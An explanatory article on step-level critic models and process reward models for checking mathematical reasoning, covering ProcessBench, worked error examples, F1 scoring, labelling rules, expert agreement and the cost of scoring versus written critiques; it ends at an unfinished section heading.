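# Step-level critique models for mathematical and multi-step reasoning

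## What a step-level critic does

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a worked solution or proof, identifies the first wrong step, and explains the error in words. Another language model has usually written the solution. People use critics to help judge mathematics that they did not write and may not have time to read closely. Developers also use them to produce feedback for the models that solve the problems.

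Most current models solve a problem by writing a chain of reasoning, which is text that works towards the answer in steps. A *step* here means one numbered unit of that text, usually a paragraph that makes one move in the argument. Developers improve these models through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

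For a problem with a numerical answer, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. That comparison ignores the steps, and wrong steps sometimes lead to a right answer. It also doesn't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. A proof is valid only if each step follows from the ones before it, so a person or a model has to read the steps.

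### The task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in a form that later work has kept. The critic receives a problem *P* and a solution divided into steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, and returns the index *i* of the first error, or −1 if every step is correct. The *first error* is the earliest step that is wrong, given everything before it. ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads, in which human experts marked the first error.

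The number is the critic's *verdict*, and a program can compare it with the experts' label. The text that the critic writes on the way to the verdict is the *critique*. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, include both in their definition of the output:

(c₁, j₁, c₂, j₂, …, cₖ, jₖ, a)

For each step in turn the critic writes a critique cᵢ and then a judgment jᵢ, which is 1 for a sound step and −1 for a wrong one. It stops at the first wrong step *k* and returns *a* = *k*. If it reaches the end without finding an error, it returns *a* = −1. The critique comes before the judgment, so the model can work through a step before it commits itself. (Yang and colleagues count steps from 1 and Zheng and colleagues count from 0, which matters to anyone who combines their data.)

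A critic's mistakes include *misses*, where it accepts a step that contains an error, and *false alarms*, where it flags a sound step. It can make both on the same flawed solution, by accepting the real error and flagging a sound step after it.

### A worked example

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution in five steps:

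- **Step 0.** The cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°*k*) for any whole number *k*.
- **Step 1.** 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **Step 2.** The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- **Step 3.** The cosine is an even function, meaning that cos(−θ) = cos θ. Therefore cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- **Step 4.** The answer is *n* = 28.

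Steps 0 and 1 are correct. The identity in step 2 lacks a minus sign and should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. A calculator confirms the error, giving about −0.883 for cos 208° and +0.883 for cos(−28°). Steps 3 and 4 reason sensibly from this false result. The right answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. The experts' label is 2, and a critic gets credit on this item only if it returns 2.

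A person who has to correct the solution, or decide whether to trust the critic, needs more than the number. A good critique of the step would read something like this:

> Step 2 contains the first error. It relies on cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false in general. For example, at θ = 30° the left side is √3/2 and the right side is −√3/2. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The cosine's symmetry about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so cos 208° = cos 152° and n = 152.

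The counterexample is the most useful part of the critique because anyone with school trigonometry can check it in a few seconds without trusting the critic. The remark about symmetry also explains how the solver made the mistake, by starting from a true fact and writing down the wrong formula for it.

Zheng and colleagues print a critique of the same solution by a larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The critique gives the verdict 2, with the same 30° counterexample and the correct identity. It also treats the symmetry about 180° as irrelevant, although cos(360° − θ) = cos θ, which it accepts, expresses that symmetry. This inconsistency doesn't affect the result, because the counterexample alone is enough to justify the verdict.

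Muddle can do more damage, as an example from Yang and colleagues shows. The problem asks for the least possible sum of four consecutive positive even integers, given that the sum is a perfect square. The solution writes the integers as *x*, *x* + 2, *x* + 4 and *x* + 6, sets 4*x* + 12 = *y*², and concludes in its second step that *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 must both be divisible by 4. Yang and colleagues mark this conclusion as the error and print two critiques of it. The first, from an untrained model, repeats the step and calls it correct. The second, from their trained critic, works through the algebra at length, finds that *y* only has to be even, and rejects the step.

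The second critique's verdict matches the label, but its mathematics is wrong because it leaves out the condition that *x* is even. For example, *y* = 4 gives *x* = 1, which the problem does not allow. When *x* is even, 4*x* + 12 leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 8, so *y* must be twice an odd number, and *y* − 2 and *y* + 2 are both divisible by 4. The solver's claim was therefore true, though the solution gave little argument for it. A test that compares only verdicts would count this critique as a success, but a student who followed it would replace a true statement with a weaker one.

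### Scoring the verdicts

The usual measure of a critic's verdicts is the F1 score. In this field it combines two figures: the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step, and the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which for accuracies *a* and *b* is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). A critic with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones therefore scores

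2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 1.08 / 1.50 = 0.72, or 72%.

The ordinary average would be 75%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, and it falls further below the ordinary average as the gap between the two figures grows.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading because it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the test. If 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, a critic that always returns −1 is 90% accurate, but its F1 score is zero because it never finds an error.

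On the school-arithmetic part of ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, accepted 100% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones. With 207 flawed and 193 correct solutions in that part, its accuracy works out to about 56%, but its F1 score of 26.8% better reflects how few errors it located. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also from 2024, located 42.5% of the errors but accepted only 7.8% of the correct solutions, for an F1 score of 13.1%.

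The F1 score can also be used to compare critics with models that give each step a number and no explanation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step whose estimated probability of being valid falls below 0.5 as the model's verdict, then calculates F1 as before.

Someone who plans to use a critic still needs to look at the two accuracies separately. If the critic with 60% accuracy on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones checks 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed, it correctly locates 60 errors and raises false alarms on 90 of the 900 correct solutions. If half of the solutions are flawed, it locates 300 errors and raises 50 false alarms. The F1 score is 72% in both cases, but someone reading the critiques sees more false alarms than correctly located errors in the first case and far fewer in the second.

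### Where the idea came from

Step-level critics combine research on critiques that help people evaluate a model's output with research on human labels for individual steps.

The first line of work began with text summaries rather than mathematics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize short summaries. People who used these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also distinguished verdicts from critiques by comparing how well a model could tell that a summary was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the second ability caught up with the first as models grew, which suggests that even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words.

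The focus on steps comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to label each step of model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They used the labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly because, when there is no easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

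They trained a process reward model on these labels to score each step for correctness, and compared it with a model trained only on whether final answers were right. Each model chose the best of 100 candidate solutions to recent mathematics and science exam questions. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the other model. Earlier work on school arithmetic had found little difference between the two kinds of training, so the advantage may depend on harder problems, larger models or more labels. The step-trained model could flag a step as a likely error but did not explain why.

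In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered programs. The reward was based on those ratings. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

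CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. This may be the most useful result for anyone who sees critics as an aid to human judgment. However, the study used short programs and did not examine errors that spread over many lines.

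In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues used general-purpose models as critics without training them for the task. They gave each model a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and asked it to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and then give the index of the earliest error.

### Why oversight needs critics now

Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues worked on *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Training from human feedback relies on people being able to recognize good work, even when they could not have produced it themselves. If the work becomes too difficult or too long to check, training may start to reward whatever looks convincing.

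The volume of mathematical work has become a problem, as well as its difficulty. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, one of them 199 pages long, on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), Scientific American predicted that mathematicians would need months to work through the release.

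Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the results four days later in *On mass-produced math*. By then three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each inference. For the rest, someone still had to check the written argument, and an objection to a particular step gives that reader a place to start.

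Even a complete formal proof may leave people with little they can read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the publication as a four-page announcement and a Lean archive of 17 million lines.

Some mathematicians already routinely use general-purpose models as critics. Idrissi (2026) describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* how he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find its flaws, and then reads it critically himself. He reports that their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as settling the matter.

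## Deciding what counts as the first error

The right verdict in the cosine example was 2 because someone had divided the solution into five steps and decided what makes a step wrong. Other choices would have given the same text a different label. Anyone who builds or tests a critic must first make these choices, and experts often disagree about them.

### Cutting a solution into steps

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to start a new one at each blank line. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that this produced very uneven steps. Some solutions had a blank line after almost every sentence, leaving fragments that made no complete point, while others packed several moves into one long paragraph. So they removed all the line breaks and asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert paragraph breaks without changing the words. The model altered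 the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

One example is a solution that finds a focus of an ellipse. The original has about ten short blocks, some containing only a displayed equation. The new version has four paragraphs, one each for reading off the centre and axes, computing the distance from the centre to each focus, locating the two foci, and choosing the answer. A reader can accept or reject each paragraph as a unit.

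How a solution is divided into steps affects a critic's score. Step 2 of the cosine example states a false identity and then applies it to 208°. If these were separate steps, the first-error label would fall on the identity alone. A critic that instead flagged the next line, cos 208° = cos(−28°), would get no credit, although that line is also false.

Splitting at blank lines works even less well for the long reasoning of newer models. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) report that it breaks up connected thoughts and creates too many steps to label. They had a language model re-segment about 2,000 long solutions, then trained a solver on the results so that it would write in self-contained steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) instead had the solver number its own steps on difficult physics questions, asking for one logical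 operation per step.

Step numbers from different datasets are hard to compare. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and many of the errors come in the first six. By contrast, *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training solvers, reports that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. It studied the unedited reasoning of a small model and used another model to locate the errors.

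### What makes a step wrong

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- **Mathematical errors** are wrong calculations, algebra or uses of a formula, like the false cosine identity.
- **Logical errors** are invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions. An example is concluding that a number divisible by 4 and by 6 must be divisible by 24, when 12 is not.
- **Conceptual errors** are misunderstandings of an idea or of the problem, such as treating cards drawn without replacement as independent.
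- **Completeness errors** are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the validity of the solution.

Annotators could also use their own judgment, and they did not have to name the kind of error. Yeadon and colleagues asked for an error type in a pilot study but dropped the question because two categories accounted for 74.5% of the answers.

The difficult case is a true claim with no adequate justification, known as a *justification gap*. Under ProcessBench's rule, a gap is an error only if it affects validity. Suppose a solver divides both sides of an equation by *x* without mentioning zero. The omission is harmless if *x* is given as positive, but if *x* could be zero, the step may lose a solution.

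Proof graders are usually stricter. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system that writes, checks and revises proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their instructions to the checker separate two kinds of problem:

- A *critical error* breaks the logical chain, for example by inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The checker explains the error and skips everything that depends on it, but still examines independent parts of the proof, such as other cases.
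- A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be correct but whose argument is incomplete. The checker explains what is missing, assumes the conclusion, and continues.

Either an error or a gap prevents a proof from counting as fully correct. However, Huang and Yang acknowledge that a minor gap may not be well defined, because some readers may see a gap where others see a concise argument. They also found that their checker sometimes flagged steps that mathematicians would consider almost trivial.

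*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems, also requires support for each claim. A step that derives X from Y gets no credit if the solution has not properly justified Y. In physics, by contrast, Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its derivation was missing.

In the earlier problem about four consecutive even integers, the solver made a true claim with little argument, and whether that step counts as an error depends on the rule. The step would pass under the physics rule but be wrong under Hard2Verify's. Huang and Yang's checker would record a gap and continue checking. Under ProcessBench's rule, the annotator would have to decide whether the missing argument affects validity, and two careful annotators could easily disagree.

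*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) offers a more practical test. A checker should report a gap if filling it would take real work, such as a new lemma, a missing case, a nontrivial inequality, or a check that a theorem's conditions hold. The checker must also name what remains unproved rather than just write "not shown". This requirement is useful for any critic because it lets a person judge whether the missing piece matters.

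### What to do after the first error

ProcessBench has no labels after the first error, which avoids having to decide whether later steps that build on the error are correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solver who finds *x* = 2 when the right value is 3. The later steps may follow from 2 by valid algebra, so it is unclear whether to call them correct.

Some uses need a label for every step, and the simplest rule is to label every step after the first error as wrong. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule starting at the first unjustified step, which can place the error earlier than ProcessBench would.

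A third rule, used in Hard2Verify, counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one, so a solver gets no credit for correct work that starts from a wrong number. Yang, He and colleagues explicitly state that a later step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) uses a similar rule for reasoning about sound recordings.

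InT ignores errors that the solver later retracts. It defines a *critical error* as a step containing a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning and that no later step corrects or disputes.

One example asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The right answer is 2,026. The solver claims that a finite number of blocks would force the sequence to repeat, and concludes that there must be infinitely many. The claim is false, because a sequence of 0s and 1s has at most 2²⁰²⁵ such blocks and need not repeat. The solver makes the claim at step 14 and still relies on it at step 145, so the claim meets both parts of the test.

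A short calculation of 17 × 6 + 4 shows how the rules differ when the solver does notice the mistake:

| Rule | Step 0: 17 × 6 = 112 | Step 1: 112 + 4 = 116 | Step 2: Wait, 17 × 6 = 102 | Step 3: 102 + 4 = 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Make all later steps wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Follow the reasoning | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |
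| Ignore retracted errors | not critical | not critical | correct | correct |

The correct verdict is 0 under the first three rules and −1 under the last.

Ignoring errors that the solver later retracts makes sense for InT because its purpose is to find the step that ruined a failed attempt. Long reasoning often includes false starts, and a solver that recovers from one doesn't need a correction there. The stricter rules seem better for a finished proof, because a reader may rely on a false statement without noticing that the solver retracts it later.

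Yeadon and colleagues distinguish trying an idea from asserting something false. A solver may propose, test and abandon an approach without making an error, but a false claim made along the way is still an error, even if the solver corrects it. When their annotators discussed the pilot, they disagreed most about how to treat such exploration.

The choice of rule also affects how to interpret test results. Yang, He and colleagues tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The weakest model accepted 79% of the solutions with no wrong steps, but only 27% of those in which the solver had made and corrected a mistake. For the strongest, the rates were 98% and 88%. The researchers treat the lower acceptance of corrected solutions as a weakness, but under ProcessBench's rule these solutions contain a first error, so a model is right to reject them. *Towards Robust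 Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise treats a wrong step as wrong even when later self-correction leads to the right answer.

Locating the error may not help the solver much on its own. Yang, Bai and colleagues took 334 problems that a small model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Restarting just before the error led to a right answer in about 0.07% of new attempts, the same rate as continuing from the error. Replacing the wrong step with a suggested correction raised the rate to 1.56% when the correction drew on a reference solution, but only to 0.17% when it didn't.

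### How far experts agree

ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam before starting. They still hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all.

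The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed on the remaining solutions, and how many solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step.

| Source of problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
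| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures overstate how often annotators agreed because they leave out the discarded solutions. If the discards were spread evenly across the dataset, the first three annotators would have agreed on only about a third of all flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The true figure is probably lower, since annotators disagreed more on harder problems.

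The last column matters to anyone who judges reasoning by final answers. On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. The solvers were open models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact shares may not apply to current ones. But Yeadon and colleagues still found an error in 24 of 154 physics solutions with right answers (about 16%) when they used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not count missing justifications as errors, though most of the errors they found did not affect the result.

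Their pilot also shows that people agree much more often on whether an error exists than on where it is. Six annotators each read the same 18 solutions, which is a small sample. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

### Allowing for one step either way

Some of this disagreement concerns neighbouring steps. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) accept an error location from their critic, SCRIT, if it is within one step of the human label, because they argue that a mistake often spans consecutive steps. In one of their examples, a solver tries to find a remainder using a repeating pattern, but misidentifies the pattern in step 3 and applies it in step 4. They consider either step a reasonable place to locate the error.

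The tolerance gives more credit to lucky guesses. In a five-step solution, a critic that picks a step at random is exactly right 20% of the time and within one step 52% of the time. With the tolerance, a critic would also get credit for blaming step 3 of the cosine example, where the solver correctly uses the fact that cosine is even.

Tang and colleagues guard against this by also requiring the critic to correct the solution and reach the right answer, because critics sometimes named the right step without understanding the mistake. In a problem about handshakes, for instance, a critic identified the labelled step but then answered 22 instead of 12. The two changes work well together because the critic has more freedom in locating the error but has to show that it understands the mathematics.

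Most of the disagreement remains even with a tolerance of one step. In the physics pilot, the tolerance raised agreement on the error's location from 43% to 64%.

### What disagreement means for the best possible score

ProcessBench's figures allow a rough estimate of how a typical annotator would score as a critic. If the first three annotators agree, all of them match the final label. If it takes four or five annotators to get three matching answers, 75% or 60% of them match it. Averaged over the Omni-MATH solutions, about 83% of annotators match the label on flawed solutions and 94% on correct ones, which gives an F1 score of about 88%. This estimate is generous, because each annotator's own answer helped to decide the label and the most disputed solutions are missing.

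A critic could score higher by predicting the majority view better than a typical expert does. The real ceiling depends on how many labels are wrong. Zheng and colleagues say some may be, especially on olympiad problems, but don't estimate how many. If 10% of the labels on flawed solutions and 5% of those on correct ones were wrong, a critic that never made a mistake would score about 92%.

A critic can also lose points by following a different rule from the annotators'. The ProcessBench prompt asks for the earliest error without defining what counts as an error, so a critic that rejects every unsupported claim will sometimes flag a step the annotators allowed. Yeadon and colleagues gave their models the same definition the annotators used, which removes this source of confusion.

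It also helps to count a critic's different mistakes separately. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes accepting a flawed solution from rejecting it at the wrong step. Accepting it is more serious because the reader gets no warning. When a critic marks the wrong step, the reader still knows to look again, and experts may also disagree about which step is the first error.

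## Choosing between a model that scores steps and one that explains them

Like a critic, a *process reward model* (PRM), such as the one Lightman and colleagues trained, can locate a wrong step, but it does so by scoring each step. Scoring takes much less compute than writing a critique, so the choice depends on how many solutions someone has to check and what they plan to do with the result.

### How a process reward model works

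A classical PRM is a language model retrained on steps labelled right or wrong. At the end of each step, it outputs a probability that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues' model scores every step in a single pass over the whole solution and writes no text.

A program finds the first error by comparing each step's score with a threshold and returning the first step whose score falls below it, or −1 if none does. The choice of threshold can change the verdict. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their PRM leaned slightly towards calling steps correct, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For two of the PRMs they tested, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on school arithmetic.

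Ranking whole solutions requires a single score for each one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The alternative is to take the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step. The product puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Five steps that each score 0.95 give 0.77, while ten give 0.60. The choice made little difference when the PRM picked one of 1,860 candidate solutions to each competition problem. The product led to a right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%.

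### One solution, scored and explained

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The solution and scores below are invented.

| Step | Solution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There are 60 ÷ 4 = 15 multiples of 4. | 0.98 |
| 1 | There are 60 ÷ 6 = 10 multiples of 6. | 0.97 |
| 2 | A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by 24, so we have counted two numbers twice, 24 and 48. | 0.42 |
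| 3 | The total is 15 + 10 − 2 = 23. | 0.60 |
| 4 | The answer is 23. | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5 the verdict is 2, which is correct, but with 0.4 it is −1 and the scorer misses the error. For ranking, the product of the scores is about 0.13 and the minimum is 0.42.

A critic could return the same verdict with a critique like this:

> Step 2 contains the first error. A number divisible by both 4 and 6, such as 12, need not be divisible by 24. The numbers counted twice are the multiples of 12 (12, 24, 36, 48 and 60), so the total is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20.

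A program that only has to discard bad solutions can use the scores as they are. A person who sees 0.42 beside step 2 still has to work out whether the step is wrong and why, since the low score might only reflect unusual wording. The critique gives that person a counterexample to check, as in the cosine problem.

### How scorers and critics compared in 2024

On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues compared existing PRMs with their prompted critics. These are some of the F1 scores:

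| Model | Role | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Hardest olympiad set (Omni-MATH) | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | scorer | 47.9% | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | scorer | 70.8% | 21.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | scorer | 68.2% | 44.3% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | critic | 79.2% | 53.5% | 61.9% |
| o1-mini | critic | 93.2% | 82.4% | 87.9% |

These models are now old, but the comparison explains why many developers turned from scorers to critics. Every model did worse on harder problems, and most of the scorers declined more than the critics. Skywork's PRM came fairly close to GPT-4o on school arithmetic but got less than half of GPT-4o's score on Omni-MATH.

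Zheng and colleagues blame the training labels. Math-Shepherd's labels came from rollouts, in which a solver continues from a step many times and the share of right final answers decides the label. These labels depend on the solver, so they may not carry over to steps that another model wrote. This method also labels a wrong step as good if the solver reaches the right answer anyway, which happens more often on hard problems. The third scorer in the table, which Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, did much better. Its score still fell 24 points from the easiest set to the hardest, so better labels only partly fixed the problem.

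Critics could also use more computation than scorers, which do a fixed amount however hard the step is. A critic can redo a calculation or try an example before judging the step. That probably explains much of o1-mini's lead, since OpenAI had trained it to reason at length.

The critics in the table were different and often larger models than the scorers, so the table doesn't show that writing critiques always beats scoring steps. A weak model's critiques can be worse than a trained model's scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached only 19.9% when prompted as a critic, but 56.5% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on human labels to score steps.

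Scorers have improved since then. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained only on labels that rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on, reached 73.5%. That is more than twice the score of Math-Shepherd's model, which is the same size.

### Scorers that reason before they score

Developers have also combined the two approaches in *generative PRMs*, which write out some reasoning about a step and then give it a score. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, set out the progression. The simplest text-based scorer answers "Yes" or "No" to whether step *t* is correct, and the probability of "Yes" serves as the score:

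score = P(Yes | problem, steps up to *t*)

GenPRM first writes an analysis and a short program, runs the program, and then answers:

score = P(Yes | problem, steps up to *t*, analysis, program output)

For step 2 of the example above, the program could list the numbers up to 60 that are divisible by both 4 and 6. It would print five numbers, but the solution counted two.

Zhao and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on the same 23,000 examples. The one that scores steps directly got 60.0% on ProcessBench. GenPRM, which writes an analysis of each step before scoring it, got 75.2% with one analysis per step and 80.5% when it combined eight. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning, since GenPRM still reached 79.3% with eight analyses but no code. With a single analysis, GenPRM beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which writes no analysis, by less than two points, but the Qwen model was trained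 on about 15 times as many examples.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found a similar saving in data. They sampled step-by-step checks from an existing reasoning model and kept 1,000 in which every verdict matched the human label, using about 8,000 labels. ThinkPRM, the model they trained on these checks, beat a scorer that started from the same base model and trained on 712,000 labels, by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. It also chose better solutions to physics questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

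*StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about and judge one step at a time, rewarding judgments that match a rollout label. The best version scored 61.9%, against 39.7% for a conventional scorer built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Written reasoning accounts for only part of the difference. In a breakdown that used a slightly different labelling rule, the conventional scorer reached 35.7%, reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached 47.9%, and adding the reasoning raised the score to 60.5%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reasoning added only about two points, so a model needs some mathematical ability before it benefits from written reasoning.

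A generative PRM closely resembles a critic, and the same model can do both jobs. The main remaining difference is that a generative PRM's reasoning exists to improve the score, and a program that uses the score normally discards the reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues give an example about the surface area of a block with a small cube cut from one corner. The model produces the right argument, that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, followed by doubts, an alternative, and the conclusion that the original approach is probably correct. The verdict is right, but a reader would have to separate the argument from the rest of the text.

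Training these models doesn't ensure that their reasoning is sound, either. Khalifa and colleagues filtered their examples by verdict alone and acknowledge that some faulty reasoning may have remained. Xiong and colleagues also rewarded only the verdict. A model can therefore learn to reach the right step number through a bad argument, as in the earlier critique of the four even integers. Critics such as DeepCritic can have the same problem if their training checks only verdicts, so a model called a critic doesn't necessarily give better explanations.

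A language model's judgments can also be converted into a score. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026) labels each step +1, 0 or −1 and judges the final answer. A formula then turns the labels into one number between 0 and 1. The number is below 0.3 if the verifier rejects the final answer and at least 0.5 if it accepts it, so high step labels cannot make up for an answer that the verifier rejects.

### Ranking many solutions, and what it costs

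Scorers still have a clear advantage when someone needs to sort through a large number of solutions. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured the cost of checking 32 solutions to a problem from the AIME, a US mathematics competition:

| Task | Computation (floating-point operations) | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Write 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
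| Score each solution | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 s |
| Check each solution in writing | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ for one check each | 3,424 s for two checks each |

One written check took about 76 times as much computation as one score. The scorer took about 0.05 seconds per solution, while two written checks took about 107 seconds. Part of the gap comes from model size, since the scorer had 1.5 billion parameters and the written checker had 32 billion. The scorer gave one number per solution rather than one per step, but a classical PRM also needs only a single pass, so it should take a similar amount of computation at the same model size. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists other comparisons, with ratios ranging from about 5 times the running time to about 900 times as many output tokens.

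Scores that take little compute to produce were useful only when combined with voting. On the 2025 AIME, the most common of 32 answers was right 66.6% of the time. The answer with the highest score was right only 60.8% of the time, because a large pool tends to include a wrong solution that the scorer rates very highly. Grouping the solutions by answer, averaging the scores in each group and penalizing small groups gave 69.1% accuracy. Montgomery and colleagues found that this combination beat written checks until the compute budget slightly exceeded the amount needed to generate 32 solutions. Beyond that point, extra solutions added little and written checks did better.

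This result doesn't carry over to proofs, which have no final answers to count. The scorer would have to choose alone, and that was the weakest of the three methods.

More accurate verdicts don't always lead to much better choices. StepWiser beat a conventional scorer by 22 points on ProcessBench, but the gap was much smaller when Xiong and colleagues used each to guide a solver, which wrote one step at a time and retried any step the judge rejected. Average accuracy on two sets of problems was 57.4% with no judge, 61.5% with the conventional scorer and 63.2% with StepWiser.

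Some search methods use the critiques themselves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dancing with Critiques*, had a model criticize five candidates for the next step and then use the critiques to choose one. On 198 graduate-level science questions, this raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 54.5%. The baseline was a model that evaluated its own steps, not a trained PRM, so the result doesn't show that critiques guide a search better than good scores.

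A practical compromise is to rank the candidates with a scorer and use a critic on only the top few. The survey recommends this, and *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) gives it a theoretical basis. Its algorithm gradually adds candidates and sends the highest-ranked ones to a resource-intensive verifier. If higher-scored candidates are never less likely to pass, the expected resource use stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This is a strong condition, since Montgomery and colleagues found that some of the highest scores went to wrong solutions.

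Developers also still build scorers for particular fields. *BioPRM* (October 2026) checks the steps of laboratory protocols in biology. About 85% of the steps it flagged were wrong, and it found about 70% of the wrong steps. It also sorts errors into four types, such as a wrong action or a wrong parameter. The type gives a biologist a little more information than a score, but doesn't explain why the step was flagged.

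### Rewarding individual steps in training

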